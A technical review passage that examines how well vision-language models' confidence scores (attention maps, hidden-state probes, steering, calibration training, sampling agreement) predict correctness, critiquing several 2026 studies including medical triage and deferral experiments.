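If a probe can predict correctness from a hidden state, that state contains information about whether the answer is right, but the model may not use this information when it picks an answer or writes a confidence. For example, a probe could probably predict a photograph's brightness from a hidden state even if the model writes "90%" for dark and bright photographs alike.

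An intervention tests whether the model uses a given piece of information. The researcher changes one thing, such as part of the image, a few of the numbers in a hidden state or the text of the model's reasoning, holds the rest constant and records the output. If removing a piece of evidence doesn't change the stated confidence, either the confidence didn't depend on that evidence or something else took its place.

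### Attention and the image

Many people judge a VLM's answer by its attention weights, which set how much information each token in a layer receives from each earlier one. The weights on the image tokens form a heat map over the picture, and a single bright spot on the right object looks like a reason to trust the answer.

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They measured how widely attention spread over the picture and how many separate spots it formed. Across 3,090 questions, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of spots (95% interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 with the spread. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists the study on its 2026 website without stating the track, so it may be a workshop paper.

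A correlation near zero can hide opposite trends that cancel. About 22% of LLaVA's right answers came with scattered attention, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. In about 15% of 100 wrong answers, attention was sharp and on the right object. But even on POPE alone, where every question asks whether an object is present, attention shape predicted correctness barely better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.501 and 0.505 for the three models.

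The full heat maps contain some information about whether an answer is right. A neural network that Mann and colleagues trained on the maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA predicted correctness on POPE with an AUROC of 0.725. A person couldn't do this by looking at a heat map, because the network combines thousands of weights from many layers.

To test whether the models need the regions they attend to, the researchers masked the 30% of image patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They report no comparison with masking 30% of the patches at random, so part of the drop may come from losing that much of the picture. Still, a model can depend on what it attends to even if the shape of its attention doesn't predict whether it will be right. In one example, LLaVA's attention formed three spots on a picture of three baseball players, but the model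 answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92.

### Probing and then removing

The same study trained linear probes on hidden states, using 1,000 POPE questions. A fifth of them, 200 questions, served as the test. These are the AUROCs:

| Score | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shape | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
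| Probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Probe, last five layers together | 0.957 | 0.752 | 0.970 |

The probe has a large lead for two of the three models, and chance can't explain it. Qwen2-VL got 87.4% of the POPE questions right, which leaves about 25 wrong answers in the test, but Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of only 0.01 for its AUROC of 0.971.

The row for answer probability looks wrong, however. When a model draws ten answers to a yes-or-no question, the share of "yes" is a rough estimate of the probability it gives to "yes". Counting ten answers should therefore rank about as well as the probability, or slightly worse, but here the count scores about 0.8 and the probability near 0.54. Unless the sampled replies contained reasoning before the answer, the probability baseline is probably too low, and the probe's lead over it too large.

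The probe's results were also more modest on other question sets. It beat answer probability in 7 of 12 combinations of model and question set. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, a collection of general questions about photographs, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.892 and the probe 0.795. POPE asks several questions about each photograph, and Mann and colleagues don't say whether they kept these together when they split the data into training and test sets, so the probe may have seen some of the test photographs in training.

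To find out whether the model depends on what the probe reads, they used ablation, which sets chosen numbers in a hidden state to zero while the model is running. LLaVA's hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A probe with a penalty for using many of them kept about 5 to 6%, and the researchers removed the few with the largest weights. They did the same for the other two models and also removed numbers at random:

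| Model and what was removed | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, top 5 from the probe | 200 | 54.5% | 52.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 5 at random | 200 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| PaliGemma, top 10 from the probe | 100 | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| PaliGemma, 1,000 of 2,048 at random | 100 | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, top 10 from the probe | 100 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2,000 of 3,584 at random | 100 | 55.0% | 57.0% |

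Mann and colleagues conclude that LLaVA concentrates its reliability signal in a small, fragile circuit and that the other two models spread it widely. The evidence for a fragile circuit is thin, because LLaVA's accuracy fell by only four questions out of 200. On object-identification questions, it fell from 100% to 91.7%, which could be one error in 12 questions or four in 48. The reporting is also inconsistent. A score of 96.3% is impossible on 100 questions unless it averages several runs, and the average effect of single numbers is 30 points in a figure caption but 0.5 or less in the text. The evidence that the other two models are robust is more convincing, since removing about half of a layer changed their accuracy by only a point or two.

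The ablations also measure only whether the answers stay right. This tests whether the model needs the removed numbers to answer, but not whether it uses them to state a confidence. A researcher could test that by removing the numbers, asking for a confidence and checking whether the percentage changes.

### Which layer to read

Many probes, including BICR, use the final layer, which is convenient because the model computes its output from it. A plausible reason to probe earlier layers is that the last hidden state has to produce the next token, so information that doesn't help with this may fade before the end. If the model is about to write "yes", the final layer has to represent "yes" clearly, but it may no longer represent how poorly the model could see the object.

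Mann and colleagues used validation questions to choose the layer for each model, and fixed that choice before the test. The best layers were 31 for LLaVA, 15 for PaliGemma and 25 for Qwen2-VL. They number LLaVA's 32 layers from 0, so layer 31 is the last. If they number the other models' layers the same way, the best layer for both PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL was two before the last.

For LLaVA, though, the paper gives two incompatible results. One table lists an AUROC of 0.956 for the best layer, which is the last, and 0.620 for a linear probe on a state labelled as the final layer's. Either the labels refer to different points in the network or the probes differ in some other way. The exact reading position matters a great deal if a small shift lowers the AUROC by 0.336, but the table doesn't help to choose a layer if the difference comes from how the probes were trained.

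Some of the information is present in much earlier layers. A probe on LLaVA's layer 17, just over halfway through the model, classified answers as right or wrong with 82.3% accuracy, compared with 86.3% at layer 29. The researchers also applied the model's output matrix to the hidden state at each layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see where the right answer starts to score higher than the alternatives. In LLaVA this happened at around layer 21. In PaliGemma the right answer's lead was largest at layer 14 and then shrank, which fits the idea that the last layer can lose information. This lead can't be used as a confidence score because computing it requires knowing the right answer.

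The probe in *You Only Think Once* reads a layer in the middle of the network. On 3,040 mathematics problems with diagrams, it predicted whether Qwen3.5's short answers were right with AUROCs of 0.72, 0.82 and 0.86 for the models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. The system takes a vote among several answers, weighting each by the probe's score. Giving every vote the same weight lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.3% to 52.5%. Weighting votes by token confidence instead improved on a plain majority vote by at most 0.6 points.

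The paper's explanation is that the middle layers keep visual uncertainty that disappears before the output. But it doesn't compare its probe with one on the last layer, and its probe also uses seven features of the token probabilities, so the AUROCs don't isolate the middle layer's contribution. A direct test would train the same probe at every layer of the same model on the same answers. Until someone does this for several VLMs, there isn't enough evidence to use either the last layer or a middle one by default, so it is sensible to choose the layer using validation questions.

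### Two directions in text models

If a probe can find information about correctness, the model might use the same information to state its confidence. In the preprint *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) examined this possibility in the text-only models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

The experiment used two prompts. One asked the model only to solve a problem, and the other asked it only to rate how likely it was to solve the problem. Each prompt had its own linear probe, applied to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The probe for the solving prompt predicted how often the model would get the question right in 50 attempts, and the probe for the rating prompt predicted the percentage the model would state.

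The weights of a linear probe form a vector, which points in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. The cosine similarity measures how far two such directions agree:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For the accuracy and confidence directions in Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. The two directions are like north and east on a map, where the chance of being right increases to the north and the stated confidence increases to the east.

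The accuracy and confidence probes can have perpendicular directions and still give correlated readings, because the correlation also depends on how the questions' hidden states are distributed. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the accuracy probe reads the first while the confidence probe reads the second, so their directions are perpendicular. If three questions have the hidden states (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the two readings agree perfectly. If the hidden states are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), one reading rises as the other falls.

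A cosine near zero is also common in high-dimensional spaces. In Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state, which has 3,584 numbers, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for accuracy with sets of ten for stated confidence. The average angle between the sets was 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, compared with 79.1 for random sets. The probes for accuracy and stated confidence thus appear to rely on mostly different parts of the hidden state. Their readings can therefore differ, but how much they differ has to be measured on the model's answers.

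The researchers also tested prompts that ask for both a confidence and a solution. They computed two differences in average hidden state, one between high and low stated confidence and one between high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between these differences reached 0.26, at layer 21. When it also had to solve the problem, the cosine fell to −0.63, at layer 15. If the same happens in VLMs, it might help explain why stated confidence is sometimes higher on wrong answers, though the preprint gives no AUROC that would show such a reversal in the models' stated confidence.

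Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for confidence. This is hard to accept as stated, because they prompt the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem, and they take the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore can't have contaminated those states, though announcing the task may have changed them.

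### Steering the number

The experiments up to this point only read hidden states. To test whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes, Miao and Ungar added a vector to the hidden state, a method called steering:

1. Ask for a confidence on each question under 11 prompts, most of which carry a note that pushes the model towards a higher or lower number.
2. For each question, average the hidden states that led to a confidence above 75%, and subtract the average of those that led to one below 25%.
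3. Average these differences over all questions to get one vector $\mathbf{v}$, and scale it to the length of a typical hidden state.
4. While the model writes a confidence for a new question, replace the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer with $\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$.

Step 2 compares replies to the same question, so the vector doesn't simply point from hard questions to easy ones. The strength $\alpha$ can be positive or negative. A value of 0.75 adds a vector three quarters as long as the hidden state, which is a large change.

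On a set of mathematics problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 18% at a steering strength of −0.75, 45% without steering and 86% at 0.75. Mistral's was 23%, 65% and 99% at the same settings. A vector derived from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on general-knowledge questions, though much less for Qwen, which moved from 58% to 69% over the whole range. The direction therefore affects the stated number, at least when the steering is strong.

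Steering also offers a way to correct the number. A probe predicts how likely the model is to solve a particular question, say 40%. A curve from validation questions shows which strength makes the model state 40% on average, and the system applies that strength. Miao and Ungar then averaged 50 steered replies per question. The ECE fell as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Reduction |
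|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

The paper describes the improvement as four- to sevenfold, which doesn't match these values. The gain is still substantial, but the new information in it comes from the probe, which learns from questions with known answers. Steering makes the model write what the probe predicts, so a system could skip the steering and show the probe's prediction to the user. The comparison also omits a simple baseline, which is to rescale the unsteered confidence numbers using the same validation questions. In Byun and colleagues' tests, simple rescaling cut ECE by a factor of six or more for the medical VLMs.

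The preprint presents overconfidence as a failure to read out knowledge the model has. Steering along the accuracy direction would test this more directly. If the stated confidence rose and fell with the steering, the model would already be using the accuracy signal to some extent, whereas no change would make the case for two separate signals much stronger. Both outcomes are possible in VLMs, where the image adds another source of uncertainty.

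### Training a model to state better numbers

Developers can also train the model to state a better confidence number, rather than adjusting the number from outside. *VL-Calibration* (April 2026) does this with the two-part confidence described earlier, one number for the image and one for the reasoning. Their harmonic mean, $\Phi$, stays close to the smaller of the two, so a model that reports high confidence in its algebra but low confidence in its reading of the diagram gets a low score.

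The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem several times and shifts towards the replies with the higher reward. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is a weighted sum

$$R = \lambda_1 z - \lambda_2(\Phi - z)^2 - \lambda_3(c_{\text{vis}} - \tilde{S})^2.$$

The first term rewards right answers. The second is a Brier loss like the one in BICR's training. Before weighting, this loss is 0.81 for a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 and 0.04 for a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.2.

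The third term is harder to define because nobody has marked the model's image descriptions as right or wrong. The researchers use a stand-in, $\tilde{S}$. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the probabilities of the description's words change. A large change means the description depends on the image. They combine this with the entropy of the words, so $\tilde{S}$ is high when the description depends on the image and the model is confident in its wording. A model that confidently misreads an axis label could still get a high score, so this part of the training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions.

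These are the averages over 13 sets of visual problems, before and after training on 12,000 problems:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, after | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 61.0% | 0.401 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after | 76.1% | 0.071 | 0.764 |

Part of the drop in ECE comes from better answers. If the 4-billion-parameter model had kept its old level of confidence, its 21-point accuracy gain alone would have cut the ECE by roughly 0.21, about two thirds of the total drop. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the stated confidence improved. AUROC was computed within each problem set and then averaged, so the rise can't come from telling easy sets from hard ones. The strongest competing method reached AUROCs of 0.694 and 0.670. Calibration remained poor on college-level questions, with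 an ECE of 0.335 for the smaller model.

### Hiding the model's own reasoning

A better AUROC doesn't show whether the stated confidence depends on the reasoning the model has just written or only on the difficulty of the problem. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-4B and its calibration-trained version. Besides the answer swaps described earlier, they replaced the model's description of the image with a different one. The distribution over confidence numbers hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons for the original model and in 82 to 90% for the trained one. When they replaced the reasoning, the distribution hardly changed in 18 to 23% and 34 to 48% of comparisons, respectively.

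In the next experiment, the model wrote a full solution, and the researchers then masked 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it so that the model couldn't attend to the masked part when stating its confidence. Confidence fell modestly as masking increased to 75%, then rose again when the whole solution was hidden. For an 8-billion-parameter model with the same training, average confidence was slightly higher without access to the solution than with it, even though the model's ECE was only 0.081.

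Confidence may rise at 100% masking because the damaged text is gone. A half-masked solution may lower confidence just by being damaged, whether or not the model evaluates the argument. With the whole solution hidden, the model still has the image and the question, which may be enough to produce a typical number for that kind of problem. This supports the idea that most of the number comes from the question, but it doesn't prove that the model ignores its reasoning when that reasoning is visible.

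In the third test, Yang and colleagues checked whether stated confidence changed when a model wrote phrases expressing doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These phrases appeared in 22.5% of 4,025 solutions by the original model and 57.2% of 5,666 by the trained one. The researchers asked for a confidence just before each phrase and again after the sentence containing it. Confidence changed by 0.02 or less in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one, and it did not consistently drop for either model. The trained model's confidence was therefore more responsive on this test, which goes against the idea that calibration training always makes confidence less responsive.

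The format may explain some of the other differences. According to *VL-Calibration*, the model writes its visual confidence before it starts reasoning. If Yang and colleagues kept this order, replacing the reasoning couldn't affect a number the model had already written. They average the change over both numbers, so a change in the other number would be halved. This problem doesn't affect the swaps of image descriptions, where the trained model's confidence was also much less responsive. But those swaps used text the model hadn't written, which it may handle differently.

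The two papers are compatible because they measure different things. *VL-Calibration* can claim that its stated confidence ranks answers to different problems much better than before. That is useful for deferral, where a system mostly has to decide which problems to hand off. Yang and colleagues can claim that the stated number is a poor check on a particular solution. A user who sees "90%" shouldn't take it to mean that the model has verified its reading of the diagram. Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem, as Kirin did for a text-only model, would show how much of the 0.763 remains when problem difficulty is held constant.

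Scores from inside the model have a related weakness. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, August 2026 preprint) showed that the confidence ranking can reverse while the model's answers stay exactly the same. Confidence should be partly separate from the answer, since a "yes" about a blurred photograph should get less confidence than a "yes" about a clear one. But this separation also means that a score can become unreliable without any change in the answer.

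### Two tokens instead of a numeral

Even if a model's output distribution contains a good estimate, some of it disappears when the model picks a single numeral. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoid this step with a method called CREDO. They add two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After answering and writing a short analysis of what might be wrong, the model reaches a slot for its confidence, and the software compares the logits of the two tokens:

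$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_{\text{high}} - \ell_{\text{low}})}}.$$

This is the formula for P(True) with two new tokens in place of yes and no, but the training differs. Because $c$ changes smoothly with the model's parameters, training can adjust them directly to reduce the squared gap between $c$ and its target. A written numeral is drawn at random, so the model can learn only from a reward given after the draw.

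Fan and colleagues tested the method on text-only Qwen3 models, in mathematics and programming. The table gives results from one training run per method with the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics:

| Training and source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only, written number | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| The same model, average over possible digits | 71.7% | 0.170 | 0.886 |
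| Best-ranking method that trains the written number | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 |
| Right answers only, with a separate classifier | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| Two tokens, trained only through a reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

The first two rows come from the same model and answers. Averaging over the possible digits, as Merdjanovska and colleagues did, raised the AUROC from 0.820 to 0.886, so the model's output distribution contained information missing from the written number. The untrained model showed the same pattern over three evaluation runs, where averaging raised the AUROC from 0.644 to 0.765. At least in these models, part of the gap between the stated number and the internal signal arises in the last step, when the software samples a numeral.

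Averaging hardly changed the ECE, since it doesn't correct confidence that is too high overall. The separate classifier, which works like a probe that reads the model at the confidence slot, was much better calibrated. Its AUROC came within 0.031 of CREDO's, and within 0.037 on programming tasks. These differences are modest for single training runs, and each method was scored on its own model's answers, so a developer who doesn't want to retrain the whole model would lose fairly little by using a classifier.

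CREDO has a clearer advantage in offering more thresholds. Its confidence scores on mathematics allowed 372, while the confidence numbers the model was trained to write allowed 15 to 22, so an operator using CREDO can stay much closer to an error budget.

CREDO trains the model's confidence to reflect both whether the answer at hand is right and how often the model gets that question right. During training the model attempts each question eight times, and the target for each attempt is half its own outcome and half the average outcome of all eight. If a particular answer has a 90% chance of being right but the model solves that question only half the time, the ideal score under this target is about 0.73. Fan and colleagues chose the mixture because it makes the target less noisy, but it also makes the confidence depend more on the question's difficulty, a tendency that Yang and colleagues'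 tests also suggest in VLMs.

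## Whether readouts hold up on new data and in deferral

A clinic that wants to defer doubtful cases has to choose a threshold before it knows which of the model's answers are right. A realistic test of a probe is to train it on one kind of image, fix the threshold, and count the wrong answers among those it accepts on another kind. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a good result, because the threshold can be unsuitable for the new images even when the probe still tends to rank right answers above wrong ones.

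Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) ran this test in *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy*, a preprint from the group that developed BICR and CCPS. They used the five VLMs from the BICR study, trained the probes only on everyday photographs from GQA, and then applied the probes unchanged to three sets of medical questions. SLAKE has 2,094 questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, PATH-VQA has 6,111 about pathology images, and GMAI-MMBench has more than 21,000 from many specialties.

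The simplest policy is to accept every answer that BICR scores at 0.8 or higher. If the score were calibrated, at most 20% of the accepted answers would be wrong. On half of the questions in each set, the results were:

| VLM | Radiology: accepted | Wrong among accepted | Pathology: accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.4% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 14.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 7.1% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 34.6% |
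| Gemma-3-27B | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 8.1% | 31.8% | 1.5% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | – |

The threshold was too strict for most of the VLMs on radiology and far too lenient for LLaVA-NeXT-13B. Across all three datasets, BICR and InternalInspector accepted at least some answers in 28 combinations of probe, VLM and dataset, and in 12 of those, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong. A clinic can't tell whether the threshold is too strict or too lenient for its VLM until someone checks some medical answers for correctness.

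### How many cases each score could handle

Descriptions of this study differ on the number of confidence estimators. The first version, from June 2026, compares seven. A later version adds two training-free scores, one based on token probabilities and one on entropy, which makes nine. The table shows the largest share of answers each could accept within an error budget of 10% or 20%, with the five VLMs pooled:

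| Score | Radiology, 10% | Radiology, 20% | Pathology, 10% | Pathology, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Probing (stated confidence) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P(True) | 10.1% | 29.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt Ensembles | 4.2% | 15.6% | 0 | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0 | 0 |
| CCPS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InternalInspector | 9.1% | 23.8% | 0 | 1.3% |
| BICR | 12.1% | 34.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Token probability | 11.1% | 25.1% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
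| Entropy | 10.8% | 22.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Perfect ranking | 67.7% | 76.1% | 43.9% | 49.4% |

These shares are optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold on the same answers they used to measure the errors. The last row depends only on accuracy. The VLMs got 60.9% of the radiology questions right, so a system with a perfect ranking could accept all of those answers and add wrong ones until they made up 20% of the accepted answers, which gives a share of 60.9 / 0.8 = 76.1%.

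BICR did best on radiology, but its lead over P(True) at the 20% budget is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap (30.2 to 38.8% for BICR and 25.9 to 32.6% for P(True)). It did worse than P(True) on pathology, where 47.3% of the tenth of answers it scored highest were wrong, compared with 33.8% for P(True). On GMAI-MMBench, BICR could accept 4.5% of answers at the 20% budget, the most of the original seven methods, but plain token probability could accept 10.9%.

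The cases a system can accept are also the easier ones. On SLAKE, the VLMs named the type of scan correctly 83% of the time, so a system allowed a 20% error rate could accept all of those answers without a confidence score. The VLMs were right on 43% of questions about abnormalities, and the system could accept none of those answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also sorted the questions by how much harm a wrong answer might do. Questions in the highest-harm category made up 14.9% of SLAKE but 5.3% of the answers BICR accepted. They drafted these categories with a language model and reviewed them without a clinician.

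The main advantage claimed for BICR is that it makes few confident errors. P(True) gives 41 to 45% of wrong answers a score above 0.8, while BICR does so for only 1 to 4%. But BICR rarely gives any answer a score above 0.8, so this comparison partly reflects how the two methods scale their scores. When each method accepts only its highest-scoring tenth of radiology answers, the error rates are almost the same, at 9.2% for BICR and 10.0% for P(True).

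### What marked medical cases add

A clinic could grade some of the model's medical answers and pick the most lenient score threshold that keeps the error rate among answers that pass it within 20%. In the later version of the study, the error rate on new questions still went above 20% in 14 of 36 combinations of VLM, score and dataset.

A safer rule, called Learn-then-Test, computes an upper bound on the true error rate at each of 100 candidate thresholds and picks the most lenient threshold whose bound is within the allowed error rate. There is a 95% probability that all the bounds hold at once. With this rule, the error rate exceeded 20% in one of 20 combinations, by less than one percentage point.

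The safer rule needs more marked answers. If a threshold accepts $m$ marked answers and all of them are right, the upper bound $u$ solves

$$(1-u)^m = \frac{0.05}{100\,e},$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. To get $u$ down to 20%, a clinic needs at least 39 accepted answers without a single error. It needs 82 for a 10% budget and 168 for a 5% budget, and many more if some of the answers are wrong. No score passed at 5% in any of 462 tests.

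The clinic can also spend half of its marked questions on training a new probe and use the other half to set the threshold. The table compares this with keeping the probe trained on everyday photographs and using all the marked questions for the threshold. It shows the share of radiology answers BICR could accept under the safer rule with a 20% budget, averaged over five random draws of marked questions:

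| Marked questions | Qwen3-VL-8B, old probe | Qwen3-VL-8B, new probe | Five VLMs pooled, old probes | Five VLMs pooled, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 29.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 48.7% | 5.1% | 0 | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 54.1% | 64.9% | 6.8% | 37.6% |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, training a new probe was worthwhile only with 1,000 marked questions. For LLaVA-NeXT-13B, neither approach could accept any answers, however many questions were marked. On pathology, the old BICR probes couldn't accept any answers even with 2,500 marked questions, while new probes could accept 11.4% of the pooled answers. The hidden states therefore contain useful information about pathology answers that a probe trained on everyday photographs misses.

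Much of the improvement on radiology could come from the wording of the questions. The researchers trained a classifier on the question text alone, and it reached an AUROC of 0.786 on radiology and 0.782 on pathology. Combining it with the old BICR score allowed 29.2% of the pooled radiology answers to be accepted, which is most of the increase from 6.8% to 37.6%. The new probe still adds information beyond the question text, but a clinic should try the text classifier first.

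SLAKE's questions cover only 180 images, and every image in the test half also appears among the marked questions. When the researchers recalculated the bounds for questions about new images, the new BICR probes could accept 30.6% of the pooled answers, while the old probes could accept none.

### DualRead: hidden states before and after the answer

DualRead trains its probes on medical images from the start. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, a September 2026 preprint, Xie, Hao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma1.5-4B to answer SLAKE questions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. They then froze both models, so the confidence training couldn't change any answers.

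After the model answers, DualRead runs the image, question and complete reply through the model again and collects final-layer hidden states. A small network uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model can answer the question. A linear probe uses the hidden state at the token that closes the answer to predict whether the answer it gave is right.

A second linear probe corrects the first one's prediction using the image. It needs to know which parts of the image relate to the answer, so DualRead averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens into a vector $h^{\text{ans}}$ and compares it with the hidden state $v_j$ of each image token. The weight of image token $j$ is

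$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp\bigl(\cos(h^{\text{ans}}, v_j)/0.1\bigr)}{\sum_k \exp\bigl(\cos(h^{\text{ans}}, v_k)/0.1\bigr)}.$$

An image token with a cosine of 0.5 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a cosine of 0.3. The second probe receives the weighted average of the image tokens, their plain average, and two vectors that compare the weighted average with $h^{\text{ans}}$.

The researchers train all the parts on SLAKE training answers labelled right or wrong. They use temperature scaling on separate images to calibrate two probabilities, one from before the answer and one from after it. They then average the two log-odds and convert the result back to a probability. For example, calibrated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give a final confidence of 0.79.

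These are the AUROCs on SLAKE's test questions and the averages over six medical question sets that the researchers didn't use in training:

| Score | Qwen3-VL-2B, SLAKE | Qwen3-VL-2B, new sets | MedGemma1.5-4B, SLAKE | MedGemma1.5-4B, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.535 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.502 |
| P(True) | 0.609 | 0.555 | 0.574 | 0.594 |
| SAPLMA | 0.942 | 0.697 | 0.942 | 0.687 |
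| BICR | 0.934 | 0.644 | 0.930 | 0.635 |
| DualRead | 0.952 | 0.666 | 0.947 | 0.647 |

All three hidden-state methods lose most of their advantage over chance on the new sets. DualRead does only slightly better than SAPLMA on SLAKE and worse on the new sets, so its extra parts don't seem to help a probe transfer.

The stated confidence in the table is also an unusually weak baseline. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.696 on the new sets, about the same as SAPLMA's after training. The two values are for different answers, since training raised accuracy on these sets from 45.0% to 49.4%, but they suggest that training removed much of the information in the stated confidence and that a probe partly makes up for the loss.

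### Replacing the image while the answer stays the same

A confidence score could do well on SLAKE by reflecting how easy each question is. To test whether a score depends on the image, Xie and colleagues replaced each image with another real image for which the same question has a different correct answer. They kept the pairs where the model gave the same answer for both images and that answer was correct only for the original.

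For example, a model might answer "yes" to "Is the lung healthy?" for both a healthy lung and a diseased one. Its confidence should be lower for the diseased lung. The test measures the share of pairs in which confidence is higher for the original image. Ties count as half, so a confidence score that doesn't depend on the image gets 0.5.

On SLAKE, DualRead scored 0.738 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.786 for MedGemma1.5-4B. BICR scored 0.705 and 0.804, and stated confidence scored about 0.51 and 0.50. The question and answer are the same within each pair, so DualRead must rely on the image to some extent. But it could still do well on this test by recognizing the kinds of scan on which the model often fails, without checking the answer against the image.

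DualRead scored 0.561 and 0.683 on the six new sets. The standard deviation over three training runs was about 0.1 for each score, so the Qwen result is consistent with chance.

### Repeated sampling on unfamiliar questions

Repeated sampling needs no probe, and it can adapt better to new data. Xie and colleagues drew eight answers per question and used their agreement as the confidence score. On SLAKE it was far behind DualRead, with AUROCs of 0.831 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.740 for MedGemma1.5-4B. On VQA-RAD, one of the six new sets, with 600 radiology questions, the two methods were close:

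| Score on VQA-RAD | Answers generated per question | AUROC, Qwen3-VL-2B | AUROC, MedGemma1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of two answers | 2 | 0.699 | 0.678 |
| Agreement of eight answers | 8 | 0.765 | 0.739 |
| BICR | 1 | 0.686 | 0.723 |
| DualRead | 1, plus one replay | 0.728 | 0.756 |

DualRead ranks answers better than repeated sampling for MedGemma but worse for Qwen. It takes much less computing time, so it may still be the better choice for Qwen when that time is limited.

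A score from a single pass through one model can detect errors more reliably than an ensemble of several models. Sadanandan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy Links Calibration and Paraphrase Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, moved medical VLMs from the MIMIC chest X-ray collection to PadChest. An ensemble of five fine-tuned versions of one model fell to 34.1% accuracy. Entropy from a single pass detected errors with an AUROC of 0.743, compared with 0.657 for the ensemble. For deferral, running a model repeatedly with random parts switched off worked best, keeping 21.5% of cases at a 5% error rate.

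### Blurring the part of the image that matters

Another way to find doubtful answers without training a probe is to check whether they depend on the image. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, a September preprint, uses two other networks to find the object named in the question and blurs that part of the picture. If they can't find it, the whole picture is blurred. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change from $p$ to $p'$:

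$$\text{VSI} = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{p'(v)}.$$

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the rest goes to "no", the VSI is 0.037. If the probability falls to 0.5 instead, the VSI is 0.37. Zhang calls an answer insensitive when its VSI is below 0.05, so an answer can count as insensitive even if its probability drops by ten percentage points.

Across six VLMs and three sets of questions about what is visible, 40% to 97% of the answers were insensitive. The models may still have used the images, because the rest of the picture may be enough to answer. In a test of 200 questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the whole picture left only 6% of the answers insensitive.

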